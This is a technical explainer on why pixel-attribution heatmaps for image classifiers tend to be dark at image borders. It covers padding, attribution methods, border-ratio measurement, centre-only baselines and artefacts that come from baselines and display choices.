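# Central bias in pixel-attribution heatmaps: why the borders of images receive almost no importance in image classifiers

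## What a heatmap claims about a pixel, and three reasons its borders may be dark

An attribution map, or heatmap, gives each pixel of an image a number for how much that pixel mattered to the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into a fixed set of classes such as "Pomeranian" or "tennis ball". People who build or audit classifiers use these maps to check whether a correct answer depends on the object or on something incidental in the picture. The maps tend to be bright in the middle and dark near the edges, and this pattern, called central bias, remains when the maps are averaged over many images.

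Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the probability their network gave to the correct class at each position. The probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the face was hidden and the ball was visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball"; for most other positions, it still classified it as "Pomeranian". Colouring each position by the size of the drop in a result like this gives the familiar heatmap, with a bright patch on the dog and almost nothing along the edges.

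That map is informative about the dog's face, but it is much less clear what we can conclude from it about the edges. The border band, the outer frame that takes up 10% of the width or height on each side, covers 36% of the image. In a single photograph, the border may be dark because the dog sat in the middle. A dark border in an average over many heatmaps is harder to explain this way. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ships, where one heatmap is bright on the wheelhouse and another on the sails or the bow, but the average over all of them is brightest at the centre of the image.

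### From pixels to class scores

Zeiler and Fergus's network is old and small, but later convolutional classifiers keep most of its parts. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour planes. The first layer holds 96 filters, which are 7-by-7 grids of learned weights. Each filter slides over the image two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a feature map, which is high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A rectifier, or ReLU, then replaces negative values with zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Together, the stride and the pooling shrink the maps to 55 by 55. Four more convolutional layers process the maps in a similar way, leaving 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells, some of which respond to whole dogs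 or keyboards.

A filter cannot extend past the edge of its input, so each layer's output is smaller than its input unless the input has extra pixels around it. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives the output width as i − k + 2p + 1 for a filter of width k that moves one pixel at a time over an input of width i with p extra pixels on each side. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5-by-5 filters without extra pixels reduce a 240-by-240 image to 200 by 200, which removes 30% of the area, all of it at the border. The usual remedy is zero padding, which puts a frame of zeros around each layer's input. For an odd filter width, a frame (k − 1)/2 pixels wide keeps the output as wide as the input.

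The padding zeros can alter the feature maps near the borders, though. *Mind the Pad* (2020) reports a test on an all-zero image, which has no content that could produce a pattern. The borders of the feature maps still differed from the interiors. The difference was one pixel wide in the second layer's map and grew wider in later layers.

The last step turns the final feature maps into class scores, which a softmax function converts into probabilities. There are two common ways to compute the scores. Zeiler and Fergus feed all 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 values as one list into dense layers, which have a separate weight for every value and therefore for every position, so they can learn to discount the outer cells of the final map. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced global average pooling as a replacement. The network averages each feature map over all positions and computes the scores from the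 averages. This weights all cells equally, so any underweighting of the border has to arise earlier, for instance because an edge pixel has a lower path count, meaning fewer routes through the convolutions to the final map.

Some border pixels never reach the network. Zeiler and Fergus shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 256 pixels, then kept only the central square. They used ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In its "carton" class, many images have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom-right corner. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), a classifier is unlikely to use that cue because the common centre crop removes the corner. Interpreting a dark edge therefore requires knowing whether the heatmap covers the whole photograph or only the crop.

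### What number each method assigns

The attribution methods define "how much a pixel mattered" differently. Here, S is the score of the class in question, x is the image, and x_i is one of its pixel values.

The oldest of the common methods uses the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative ∂S/∂x_i at every pixel and keeps its largest magnitude across the colour channels. A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. This measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to it. Gradient times input, x_i · ∂S/∂x_i, is closer to a measure of contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output.

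Both break down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-variable function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input made all the difference to the output. Their own method, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′, often a black image, to the actual image:

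IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The values add up to F(x) − F(x′), where F is the network's output, so each pixel receives a positive or negative share of the difference in output between the image x and the baseline x′.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides up the output, but it works backwards one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the relevances in every layer to sum to the classifier's output. In the basic rule, a unit k with relevance R_k passes to its input i the amount R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk, where a is an activation and w a weight, so each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to k. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that this rule reduces to gradient times input when all activations are piecewise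 linear and the denominators include the bias terms. Under these conditions, a dark border that appears in both methods' maps counts as only one piece of evidence.

Class activation mapping traces a class score back only as far as the last convolutional layer. For a network with global average pooling, *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) defines the map at position (u, v) as Σ_k w_k f_k(u, v), where f_k is the k-th final feature map and w_k is its weight for the class. The map's values sum to the class score. One then enlarges the map to the size of the image. For a briard, a breed of dog, the bright region is the head.

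*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to networks without average pooling. It replaces w_k with α_k, the gradient of the class score averaged over all positions of feature map k, and computes ReLU(Σ_k α_k f_k). In VGG, a widely used family of classifiers, the resulting map has 14 by 14 cells, and the border band is less than one and a half cells wide. The ReLU also sets negative values to zero, so border regions that count against the class look as black as regions that contribute nothing. Each map also covers only one class, so for a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the map for "tiger cat" leaves the dog dark.

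Occlusion, illustrated by the grey square in the opening example, covers a region and takes the drop in the class score or probability as that region's value. It is the only one of these methods that changes the image and observes the effect, and it requires one run of the network for every position of the square.

These definitions can produce very different heatmaps for the same picture. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* applies several of them to a photograph of a dog beside a book. A VGG network classified the photograph as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. There is no ground truth for deciding which map is right.

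### Four readings of a dark border

A reader can take a dark border to mean any of the following:

1. The border holds no information about the class.
2. The network does not use what is there.
3. The network cannot easily use it.
4. The method would not show it if the network did.

The claim that photographs hold no information at their borders looks false for ImageNet. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain et al., 2020) searched for small sets of pixels that keep a pretrained classifier at least 90% confident when everything else is masked. On average, 9% of the image was enough. Over 1,000 validation images, these pixels were concentrated along the borders, and for "traffic light" they lay in the sky. New networks trained on only 10% of the pixels, chosen by a similar search, still correctly classified 71.4% of test images reduced in the same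 way.

The exact positions of such pixels may depend on the search method. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, Carter and colleagues traced a cluster along the bottom border to the way their search broke ties, and a different search algorithm found different, equally sufficient sets. A classifier also selected the pixels using the whole image, so their positions may themselves carry information about the class. The result shows that border pixels can be enough for a confident classification, but not that the network relies on them when the dog is also visible.

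A border can contain useful information that a network doesn't use, as Lapuschkin and colleagues found with the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007. About a fifth of these photographs have a source tag in a lower corner. The heatmap for one classifier, built on an older technique called Fisher vectors, concentrated on the tag, while the heatmap for a deep network concentrated on the horse and rider. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened significantly and the deep network's output hardly changed. The deep network did rely on the border for "aeroplane", however. The researchers had filled out the photographs at the edges to make them square (this is different from the zero padding inside the layers), and the network used that filling, which was mostly plain blue. They missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand, but found it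 with a cluster analysis of many heatmaps.

A heatmap's border may be dark because the network cannot easily use the evidence there, even when it is in plain view. Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, found evidence of this difficulty in two standard networks. They shifted 100 ImageNet photographs until the object lay at the boundary, moving whatever left the image on one side to the other. A pretrained VGG-16 classified 7% of the shifted photographs correctly, against 70.8% of the ordinary test images, and a ResNet-50 fell from 72.1% to 5%. The two figures in each pair come from different sets of images, and 100 photographs is a small sample, but sampling noise does not produce a gap of more than 60 points. The seam that the shift leaves across the picture does not seem responsible either, since smaller shifts also created a seam and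 changed the classification only slightly.

The remaining possibility is that the map is wrong about the network. The simplest example is Sundararajan and colleagues' flat function, where an input that matters gets a zero. Maps can also make the opposite error. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image, and most maps of the class activation type still gave positive scores there. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from results whether the model or the attribution method is at fault, which is why they argued from axioms instead.

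### Where the bias comes from, and the order of the checks

Central bias has three possible sources. The first is photographer's bias in the training images: people tend to place the subject near the middle and at a typical size. The second is the architecture. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* reports centre-focused maps from convolutional networks with random weights, even on random inputs, and traces them to zero padding and the growth of receptive fields (the part of the input that can influence a unit). Vision transformers, which don't use stacked convolutions, largely lacked the effect. The third is the attribution method, which can darken a border by itself, for example when the edge pixels happen to match the baseline.

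The sources can also reinforce one another. Szabó and Horváth trained networks to find handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. When networks trained only on digits in the centre were tested on digits at the edge, their loss was more than 16,000 times higher. For networks trained on digits at the edge, the loss was only about 1.9 times higher in the centre. Unfamiliar positions alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Szabó and Horváth suspect that zero padding makes the edge unusual, and that a network learns to handle it only if objects appear there during training. The results of their remedies fit this account. VGG-16 reached 62% on the shifted photographs after retraining with large random shifts, and 66% when its padding wrapped around to the opposite edge instead of using zeros. The second figure is weaker evidence, because wrap-around padding suits a test that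 shifts images by wrapping them around.

A dark border therefore needs several checks, starting with the easiest, which are measuring the bias against a map that marks only the centre and then ruling out the attribution method and the display as causes. The next checks examine the training images and the architecture, and include a comparison with an untrained copy of the network. The final checks change the image itself by moving the object, hiding the border and planting a known cue there, because these changes directly test what the network uses.

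## Measuring central bias and comparing heatmaps with a map that only marks the centre

Judging central bias by eye is unreliable, because the colour scale and the choice of examples both affect how dark a border looks. It is better to compare the share of the attribution that falls in the border band with the band's share of the area. The calculation needs many heatmaps from the same network and the same method, and has four steps:

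1. Make every value non-negative, either by taking absolute values or by keeping only the positive ones.
2. Divide each map by its sum, so that its values add up to one.
3. Average the maps pixel by pixel.
4. Add up the average map over the border band and divide the result by the band's share of the area.

The result, called the border ratio, is 1 if border pixels receive as much attribution as the average pixel and 0 if they receive none.

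If the interior spans 0.8 of the image's width and height, the border band covers 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the area. Suppose, as an invented example, that the band holds 9% of the attribution. The border ratio is then 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25. The interior holds the other 91% on 64% of the area, a ratio of 1.42, so an interior pixel receives on average 5.7 times as much attribution as a border pixel.

The second step matters because the totals of heatmaps can differ a lot between images. Suppose one map has a total of 100, with 5% at the border, and another has a total of 1, with 60% at the border. If we add up the raw values, the border holds 5.5% of the attribution, and the second map has almost no influence on the result. If we normalise each map first, the border holds 32.5%.

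If the network receives only a centre crop, the calculation must include only pixels inside the crop, because those outside would add zeros to the border band and lower the ratio. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* for all the maps and scores of their detector for AI-generated photographs.

### Signed values, classes and sample size

Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation give negative values to pixels that count against the class, so the first step requires choosing between signed and absolute values. Signed values can cancel when added, so a border with +3 in one corner and −3 in another would seem empty. Absolute values prevent this, but they turn random noise around zero into positive values across the whole map, which pulls the ratio towards 1. If we added evenly spread noise equal in total to the importance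 in the first example's maps, their border ratio would rise from 0.25 to about 0.63, and a strong central bias would look moderate.

Computing the ratio separately for positive and negative values is therefore useful. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) use a similar split to score heatmaps against object outlines. They divide a map R into R⁺ = max(R, 0) and R⁻ = max(−R, 0), then measure how much of R⁺ lies inside the outline and how much of R⁻ lies outside it. The same split gives two ratios for the border band. If the ratio is low for R⁺ and close to 1 for R⁻, the border contributes evidence against the class but little evidence for it. The split does not work for Grad-CAM, whose maps have no negative values.

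An average over all classes can also hide a few unusual ones. If 90 classes have a border ratio of 0.2 and ten have a ratio of 1, the overall ratio is only 0.28, assuming each class has the same number of images. Calculating the ratio separately for each class shows which classes have high ratios and are therefore worth searching for cues like the source tags on the horse photographs.

The number of images needed depends on how much the maps vary. Because every map sums to one, the border share of the average map equals the mean of the individual border shares, so the usual standard error of the mean applies. Suppose the shares in the example have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The 95% interval around the ratio of 0.25 is then about ±0.11 with 25 images and ±0.02 with 600. Ratios for individual classes are harder to estimate precisely, since each class may have only 25 images.

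The standard error assumes independent images. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited photographs of only 217 distinct scenes, so they resampled whole scenes when they computed their intervals. Results can also vary between training runs. Cedro and Chlebus drew 200 test images for each of three training runs, which gives 600 maps per architecture. Many images are enough for a claim about one particular network, but three training runs are few for a claim about an architecture, however many images there are.

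### Why heatmap scores need a centre-only baseline

A low border ratio does not show that the maps follow anything in the images. A centre-only map can have the same ratio. The usual choice is a Gaussian,

G(x, y) = exp(−((x − x_c)² + (y − y_c)²) / 2σ²),

where (x_c, y_c) is the middle of the image and σ sets the width of the blob. The map is the same for every photograph and every network. With σ at 22% of the width of a square image, its border ratio is about 0.26, practically the same as that of the invented heatmaps above.

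A map that only marks the centre often lands on the object in an image, because of the photographer's bias that *Corner Cases* (2025) notes in classification datasets in general. A heatmap's score for landing on the object therefore has to be compared with the centre-only map's score on the same images. Comparing it with a random map's score is too lenient.

The simplest of these tests is the pointing game. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) used it with three convolutional networks in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They gave the method the name of an object category in the image and took the highest point of the resulting map. The point counted as a hit if it lay on an object of that category or within 15 pixels of one. They allowed this margin because some maps were only seven cells across. The score is the percentage of hits in each category, averaged over the categories.

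They used 4,952 test images from PASCAL VOC 2007, where bounding boxes mark the objects, and 40,137 images from COCO, a dataset of more crowded scenes where exact outlines mark them. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the objects of the named category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The baseline always points at the middle of the image. These are the results for GoogLeNet, in percent:

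| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Class activation mapping | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The last row shows the method Zhang and colleagues proposed. It passes a probability backwards through only the positive weights and subtracts the map for "not this class".

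The 80.8% for class activation mapping is less impressive when compared with the first row, where pointing at the middle already gets 69.5%. The method closes a little over a third of the remaining gap to 100%. For CNN-S, an older network, relevance propagation scored 68.1% on VOC, which is lower than the centre baseline. On COCO the baseline is much weaker, so a high score there is better evidence that a map follows the object. The difficult subset also helps, but Zhang and colleagues selected it by size and not by position, so the centre still gets 42.6% of the VOC cases right.

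The pointing game uses only one pixel of each map. The energy-based pointing game, a variant in the survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), divides the sum of the heatmap inside the object's bounding box by the sum over the whole map. Central objects inflate this score too. If the box spans the middle half of the image's width and height, a quarter of its area, a uniform map scores 25%, while the Gaussian with σ at 22% of the width scores 58%.

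### Choe and colleagues' test of localisation methods

The best-known use of the centre baseline comes from weakly supervised object localisation, where researchers train a classifier with class labels only and then use its heatmaps to find objects. After class activation mapping appeared, a series of papers reported steady progress over it. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, suspected that much of this progress came from tuning, because researchers had used location labels to choose thresholds and other settings, and had done so differently in each paper.

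They therefore gave every method the same small set of images with known object locations. This set had 10 images per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB (a dataset of 200 bird species) and 25 for a 100-class selection from OpenImages. For each combination of method, network and dataset, they tried 30 random settings, kept the one that did best on this set and tested it on separate images. The networks were VGG, Inception and ResNet-50.

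Neither of their two metrics requires choosing a threshold in advance. For ImageNet, they cut the heatmap at a threshold, drew a box around each connected region, and counted the image as correct if the best box overlapped the true one enough. The score, MaxBoxAccV2, uses the threshold that works best over the whole dataset and averages the results for three degrees of overlap. For CUB and OpenImages, they compared the pixels above the threshold with the object's outline, at each possible threshold. This gives precision (the share of selected pixels that lie on the object) and recall (the share of the object that is selected). The score, mPxAP, is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the classes.

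Both metrics depend only on the order of the pixel values, so the width σ of the Gaussian does not affect the centre baseline's score and needs no tuning. Any threshold selects a disc around the centre, and changing σ only changes which threshold selects a given disc.

| | ImageNet (MaxBoxAccV2) | CUB (mPxAP) | OpenImages (mPxAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-only map | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| Class activation mapping | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
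| Network trained on the few location labels | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 |

Class activation mapping beat the centre-only map by 13 to 15 points on each dataset, so its maps respond to where the object is. But the centre-only map, which ignores the image, already reached most of each score. None of the five later methods with results on all three datasets improved on class activation mapping on average. A sixth, GC-Net, was tested only on ImageNet, where it scored 48.3 with the Inception network, slightly below the centre-only map.

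For the last row, Choe and colleagues also used the few labelled images to train a network directly to mark objects. On the birds, this network scores 29 points higher than the centre-only map, and class activation mapping closes about half of that gap. With randomly chosen settings, class activation mapping reached only 45.0 on the box metric, against 54.4 for the centre-only map. Choe and colleagues suspect that this is because most of the birds are in the middle.

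They also tested attribution methods on OpenImages, where the centre-only map scored 46.7. Plain gradients scored 54.8, integrated gradients 57.5 and class activation mapping 60.5. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, scored 44.4 when applied to plain gradients, lower than the centre-only map.

SmoothGrad's scores for the three networks are 49.1, 48.3 and 39.6, which average 45.7, not the printed 44.4. Both averages are below the baseline only because of ResNet-50. SmoothGrad did slightly better than the centre-only map with VGG and Inception, so these results are weak evidence that it is worse in general.

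The scores of the gradient methods also depend on heavy smoothing. Gradient maps are noisy, so Choe and colleagues blurred them, found that more blurring gave better localisation, and settled on a kernel size of 127, more than half the width of a 224-pixel input. This much blur can turn scattered points into one broad patch. The blurred maps may outperform the centre-only map partly because they follow the object, but blurring may also have made them more like a centre-only map.

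A low localisation score doesn't necessarily mean that a heatmap is wrong about the network, either. In an example from Choe and colleagues, water fills a large part of many duck photographs while the duck's feet are rarely visible, so a patch of water can be better evidence for "duck" than a patch showing feet. If a classifier relies on the water, a faithful heatmap highlights the water and gets a lower localisation score. Choe and colleagues prove that in such cases no threshold separates the object from the background, even when the heatmap's values equal the true class probabilities. Beating the centre-only map shows that a heatmap tracks the object's position, but not that the network uses the object's pixels.

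### What recent evaluations do with the baseline

Localisation scores are still common. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) presents better localisation on a vision transformer as the main practical result of a new family of attribution rules. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) evaluates its training method on CUB with Choe and colleagues' code and box metric. Choe and colleagues report a score of 54.4 for the centre-only map on the same dataset and metric.

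Only some papers report the baseline next to their results. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) includes it in a table of pointing game scores, where the centre scores 27.8%, gradients 37.7% and Grad-CAM 54.2%. The table of scores in Cedro and Chlebus's comparison of 11 networks and five attribution methods has no baseline row, which makes some of the numbers difficult to interpret.

One of their datasets contains photographs of cats and dogs, in which the animal's outline covers 29.7% of the image on average. If the outline contains n pixels, their first metric takes the n highest-ranked pixels and reports the share that falls inside the outline. A random map would score about 0.30, and integrated gradients scored slightly better, between 0.33 and 0.36 depending on the network.

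A rough calculation suggests that a centre-only map would do better than that. Suppose each animal is a disc that covers 29.7% of a square image. A disc that large cannot be far from the middle without leaving the picture. Even if the disc is pushed into a corner, a centre-only map scores about 0.45, close to the best Grad-CAM result in the table (0.46). Real animals vary in size and shape, and some extend past the edge of the photograph, so the true value could be lower. But the baseline could plausibly be above every integrated-gradients score, and it would have required almost no computation.

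Cedro and Chlebus's second metric averages the precision for positive values and the precision for negative values. They set the baseline at 0 for methods that produce only positive values, such as Grad-CAM. However, a uniform positive map would score about 0.15 on the pet photographs, which is half the share of the image area inside the outline. Grad-CAM's scores for the two vision transformers, 0.155 and 0.158, are barely higher than that, although they look clearly better against a baseline of 0.

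Kuturin and colleagues apply the strictest rule. They compare each heatmap for their detector with three controls that ignore the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre, and a map of the outlines in the image. They delete the region each map highlights and measure how much the detector's score changes. A heatmap passes only if deleting its region changes the score more than deleting the best control's region, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

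Comparing the heatmaps with a centre blob and a random map changed how the results were interpreted. On photographs that an AI tool had edited in one place, the chosen map had the highest pixel precision for finding the edited region, but it only matched the centre blob, so localisation alone gave no reason to prefer it. In the deletion test, the chosen map beat a random map, while the centre blob did not. On fully generated photographs, the centre blob was even worse than random, perhaps because the traces of generation are spread over the whole frame. The centre is a strong control when the evidence is an object, but other tasks may need a different one.

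### The correction from gaze research, and how it can go too far

Researchers who study eye movements met the same problem earlier. They build models that predict where people will look in an image and call the predictions saliency maps, although these describe human gaze rather than how a classifier works. People look towards the middle of almost any picture, so a model can score well by always predicting the middle.

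Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compared eight metrics on 300 images, each viewed by 39 people. The most widely used metric is the AUC, the probability that a map gives a higher value to a point where somebody looked than to a comparison point. When the comparison points came from anywhere in the image, a map that only marks the centre scored 0.78, close to the 0.80 scored by using one person's gaze to predict other people's.

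The shuffled AUC takes its comparison points from places where people looked in other images. Since these points are also mostly central, a map doesn't score higher just for being bright in the middle. The centre-only map dropped to 0.51, which is almost chance level, while the single person's gaze still scored 0.64.

Information gain, another of the eight metrics, instead compares the map with a baseline at each point where somebody looked:

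IG = (1/N) Σ_i Q_i [log₂(ε + P_i) − log₂(ε + B_i)]

Here Q_i is 1 where somebody looked and 0 elsewhere, N is the number of points where Q_i is 1, P is the predicted map, B is the centre baseline, and ε is a small constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. Subtracting logarithms in effect divides the prediction by the baseline, so the centre-only map scores exactly zero.

The correction can reverse a ranking. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, recorded the gaze of 2,993 adults by webcam while they looked at 83 news images. On the ordinary AUC, a centred Gaussian scored 0.715 and beat all six gaze models, the best of which scored 0.692. When the comparison points came from gaze on the other images, the Gaussian fell to 0.502, below all six models, which scored between 0.513 and 0.543.

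We can apply both ideas to attribution maps. For a shuffled score, we take the comparison points from the positions of objects in other images. For the ratio, we divide each heatmap by the average heatmap, which leaves only the difference from the usual pattern. The average could also come from an untrained copy of the network, which would remove only the part of the pattern that exists before training.

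However, an average heatmap may be bright in the middle because the objects are there and the network uses them. Sirotkina's data hint at this. A map built from the gaze of other people who saw the same image should be an excellent prediction, but its score fell from 0.735 to 0.547 after the correction because those people did look at the middle.

An invented example shows the effect on heatmaps. Suppose ten images are each divided into left, centre and right cells, and the object is in the centre in eight images, on the left in one and on the right in one. Suppose also that the network always uses the object and the heatmaps are correct, with 80% of the attribution on the object's cell and 10% on each of the others. The average heatmap then has 17% of the attribution on the left, 66% in the centre and 17% on the right.

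Dividing the heatmap of an image with a central object by this average gives cells of 0.1/0.17 = 0.59, 0.8/0.66 = 1.21 and 0.59, or 25%, 51% and 25% after normalising. The object's share falls from 80% to 51%, although the original map was right. In the image with the object on the left, the object's share rises to 86%. If the object had been in the centre of all ten images, dividing by the average would have produced ten flat maps, as if the network relied equally on every part of the picture.

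The shuffled score is better for comparing methods. If ties count as half, the correct heatmaps score 0.83 with evenly spread comparison points, and a centre-only map scores 0.73. The shuffled score, which takes its comparison points from the objects in the other nine images, gives 0.69 and 0.50. The gap is larger, and the centre-only map is at chance, as it should be. But the entire gap comes from the two images with an object at the side. In the other eight, the correct heatmap and the centre-only map are identical, so no scoring method can separate them.

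Division also amplifies noise at the edges. In the first example of this section, the average border pixel has a value 5.7 times lower than the average interior pixel, so dividing by the average map makes the same noise look 5.7 times brighter at the border than in the interior. A border that lights up only after the correction is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. A shuffled score is useful for ranking attribution methods if it is reported with the uncorrected score and the centre-only baseline. The uncorrected map is a better starting point for judging whether a particular border is dark for a good reason.

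## Ruling out effects of the attribution method and the display

Some attribution methods and plotting routines produce dark borders even for a network that depends equally on every pixel, so a low border ratio alone does not show that the network depends less on the borders. A reader can check the mechanism behind each of these effects, usually in a few minutes.

### Colour scales and clipping

Plotting software often divides a heatmap by its largest value before assigning colours, so one very large value can make every other pixel look black. In the invented example with a border ratio of 0.25, the average border pixel has a quarter of the map's mean value. If the largest value is 25 times the mean, the average border pixel is shown at 1% of full brightness, which most people can't distinguish from black.

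A logarithmic scale makes such values visible. If the scale covers three powers of ten below the maximum, a pixel at 1% of the maximum gets a third of full brightness, while a true zero stays black. Colouring pixels by rank also works, but it discards the size of the differences. If every border pixel has a lower value than every interior pixel, the border looks equally dark whether it is 1% lower or 100 times lower. If a border that looks black on a linear scale shows a pattern that follows the picture when the same map is plotted logarithmically or by rank, its values are small but not zero. Speckle without such a pattern may only be noise, which logarithmic and rank scales both amplify.

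Clipping the highest values in a heatmap makes the rest of the map brighter. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) clips its maps at the 99th percentile for this reason. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, by default gives full brightness to the top pixels that together hold 2% of the total attribution. If a single pixel holds more than 2%, this rule clips nothing, and the rest of the map stays dark.

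Captum's "positive" setting clips negative values to zero, so a border that counts against the class turns black. Seldon's plotting function shows absolute values by default, so the same border would look bright. The colour scale also affects how bright or dark a border looks. Captum's *TorchVision Interpret* tutorial uses a scale that runs from white to black over the lowest quarter of the range and stays black above that. A border pixel at 10% of the maximum therefore gets 40% of the full colour, compared with 10% on a linear scale. The border ratio should always be calculated from the raw numbers, because capping the brightest pixels lowers the interior's total and raises the ratio.

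### Pixels that match the baseline

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient at each pixel by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the pixel and the baseline input. If the two are equal, the attribution is zero, however large the gradient is. A black frame therefore receives no attribution with a black baseline, even if the network uses it. The attributions must still add up to F(x) − F(x′), so other pixels receive the frame's contribution.

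A network with only two pixels shows how much can depend on this. Suppose its output is F = x₁(1 − x₂), where x₁ is a pixel on the object, x₂ is a pixel in the frame, and both run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The output is high only if the object is bright and the frame is dark. For a white object in a black frame, the output is 1, and integrated gradients divides it up as follows:

| Baseline | Object pixel | Frame pixel |
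|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The last row adds up to 0.75 because the output for the grey baseline is already 0.25. All three rows follow the formula correctly and use the same network. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the frame doesn't matter, although turning it white would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

The same thing happens with real photographs. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin cancer because the lesions are dark and would get almost no importance. Colours other than black can also be invisible, because many programs first subtract the average colour of the training images, and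 a baseline of zeros then stands for that average. For ImageNet, the mean is a uniform grey image, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), so a grey border would disappear.

Other baselines have their own weaknesses at the border:

- A blurred copy of the image hides smooth areas, since blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Clear sky or an out-of-focus wall at the edge will look unimportant.
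- Random noise matches some pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces this problem.
- The image that differs as much as possible from the original has no matching pixels, but it still contains a lot of information about the original, so it is a poor stand-in for "nothing there".
- Expected gradients, a variant that averages over many training images as baselines, has no single invisible colour, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out. It still gives zero to a pixel that has the same value in the input and in every training image. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* also shows an example in which it overstates the background.

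The choice of baseline also affects the measured quality of the map. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18. Their score is higher when the class probability rises quickly as the map's top pixels appear and drops quickly as they disappear. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

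Blur is not always the best baseline. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines and found that their effects depended on the network. For EVA-02, a vision transformer, switching from zeros to blur worsened the deletion score from 0.537 to 0.564 (lower is better). Deletion tests also have to fill in the pixels they remove, which can favour a baseline that resembles the fill. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

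For a dark border, computing the map twice, with a black and a white baseline, is usually enough, because no pixel can match both. If the border ratio is much higher with the white baseline, the black one was probably suppressing the border's attribution. Plotting the average gradient without the factor x_i − x′_i also helps, because it shows whether a zero attribution came from the network or from the subtraction. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's score for the baseline is close to zero, since otherwise the map explains only part of the output.

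### Uneven coverage in occlusion and random masks

Occlusion can darken the border of a heatmap because the sliding window covers border pixels less often. Suppose a window 5 pixels wide slides along a row of 20 pixels, one pixel at a time, without leaving the row. Of its 16 positions, one covers the first pixel, two cover the second, and five cover any pixel from the fifth to the sixteenth. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so a 5-by-5 window covers a corner pixel once and an interior pixel 25 times.

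If the program adds up the score drops for all windows that cover a pixel, the heatmap also reflects how many windows cover each pixel. Even for a network whose score drops by the same amount wherever the window is, the summed map is 25 times brighter in the interior than at the corner, and its border ratio is 0.40.

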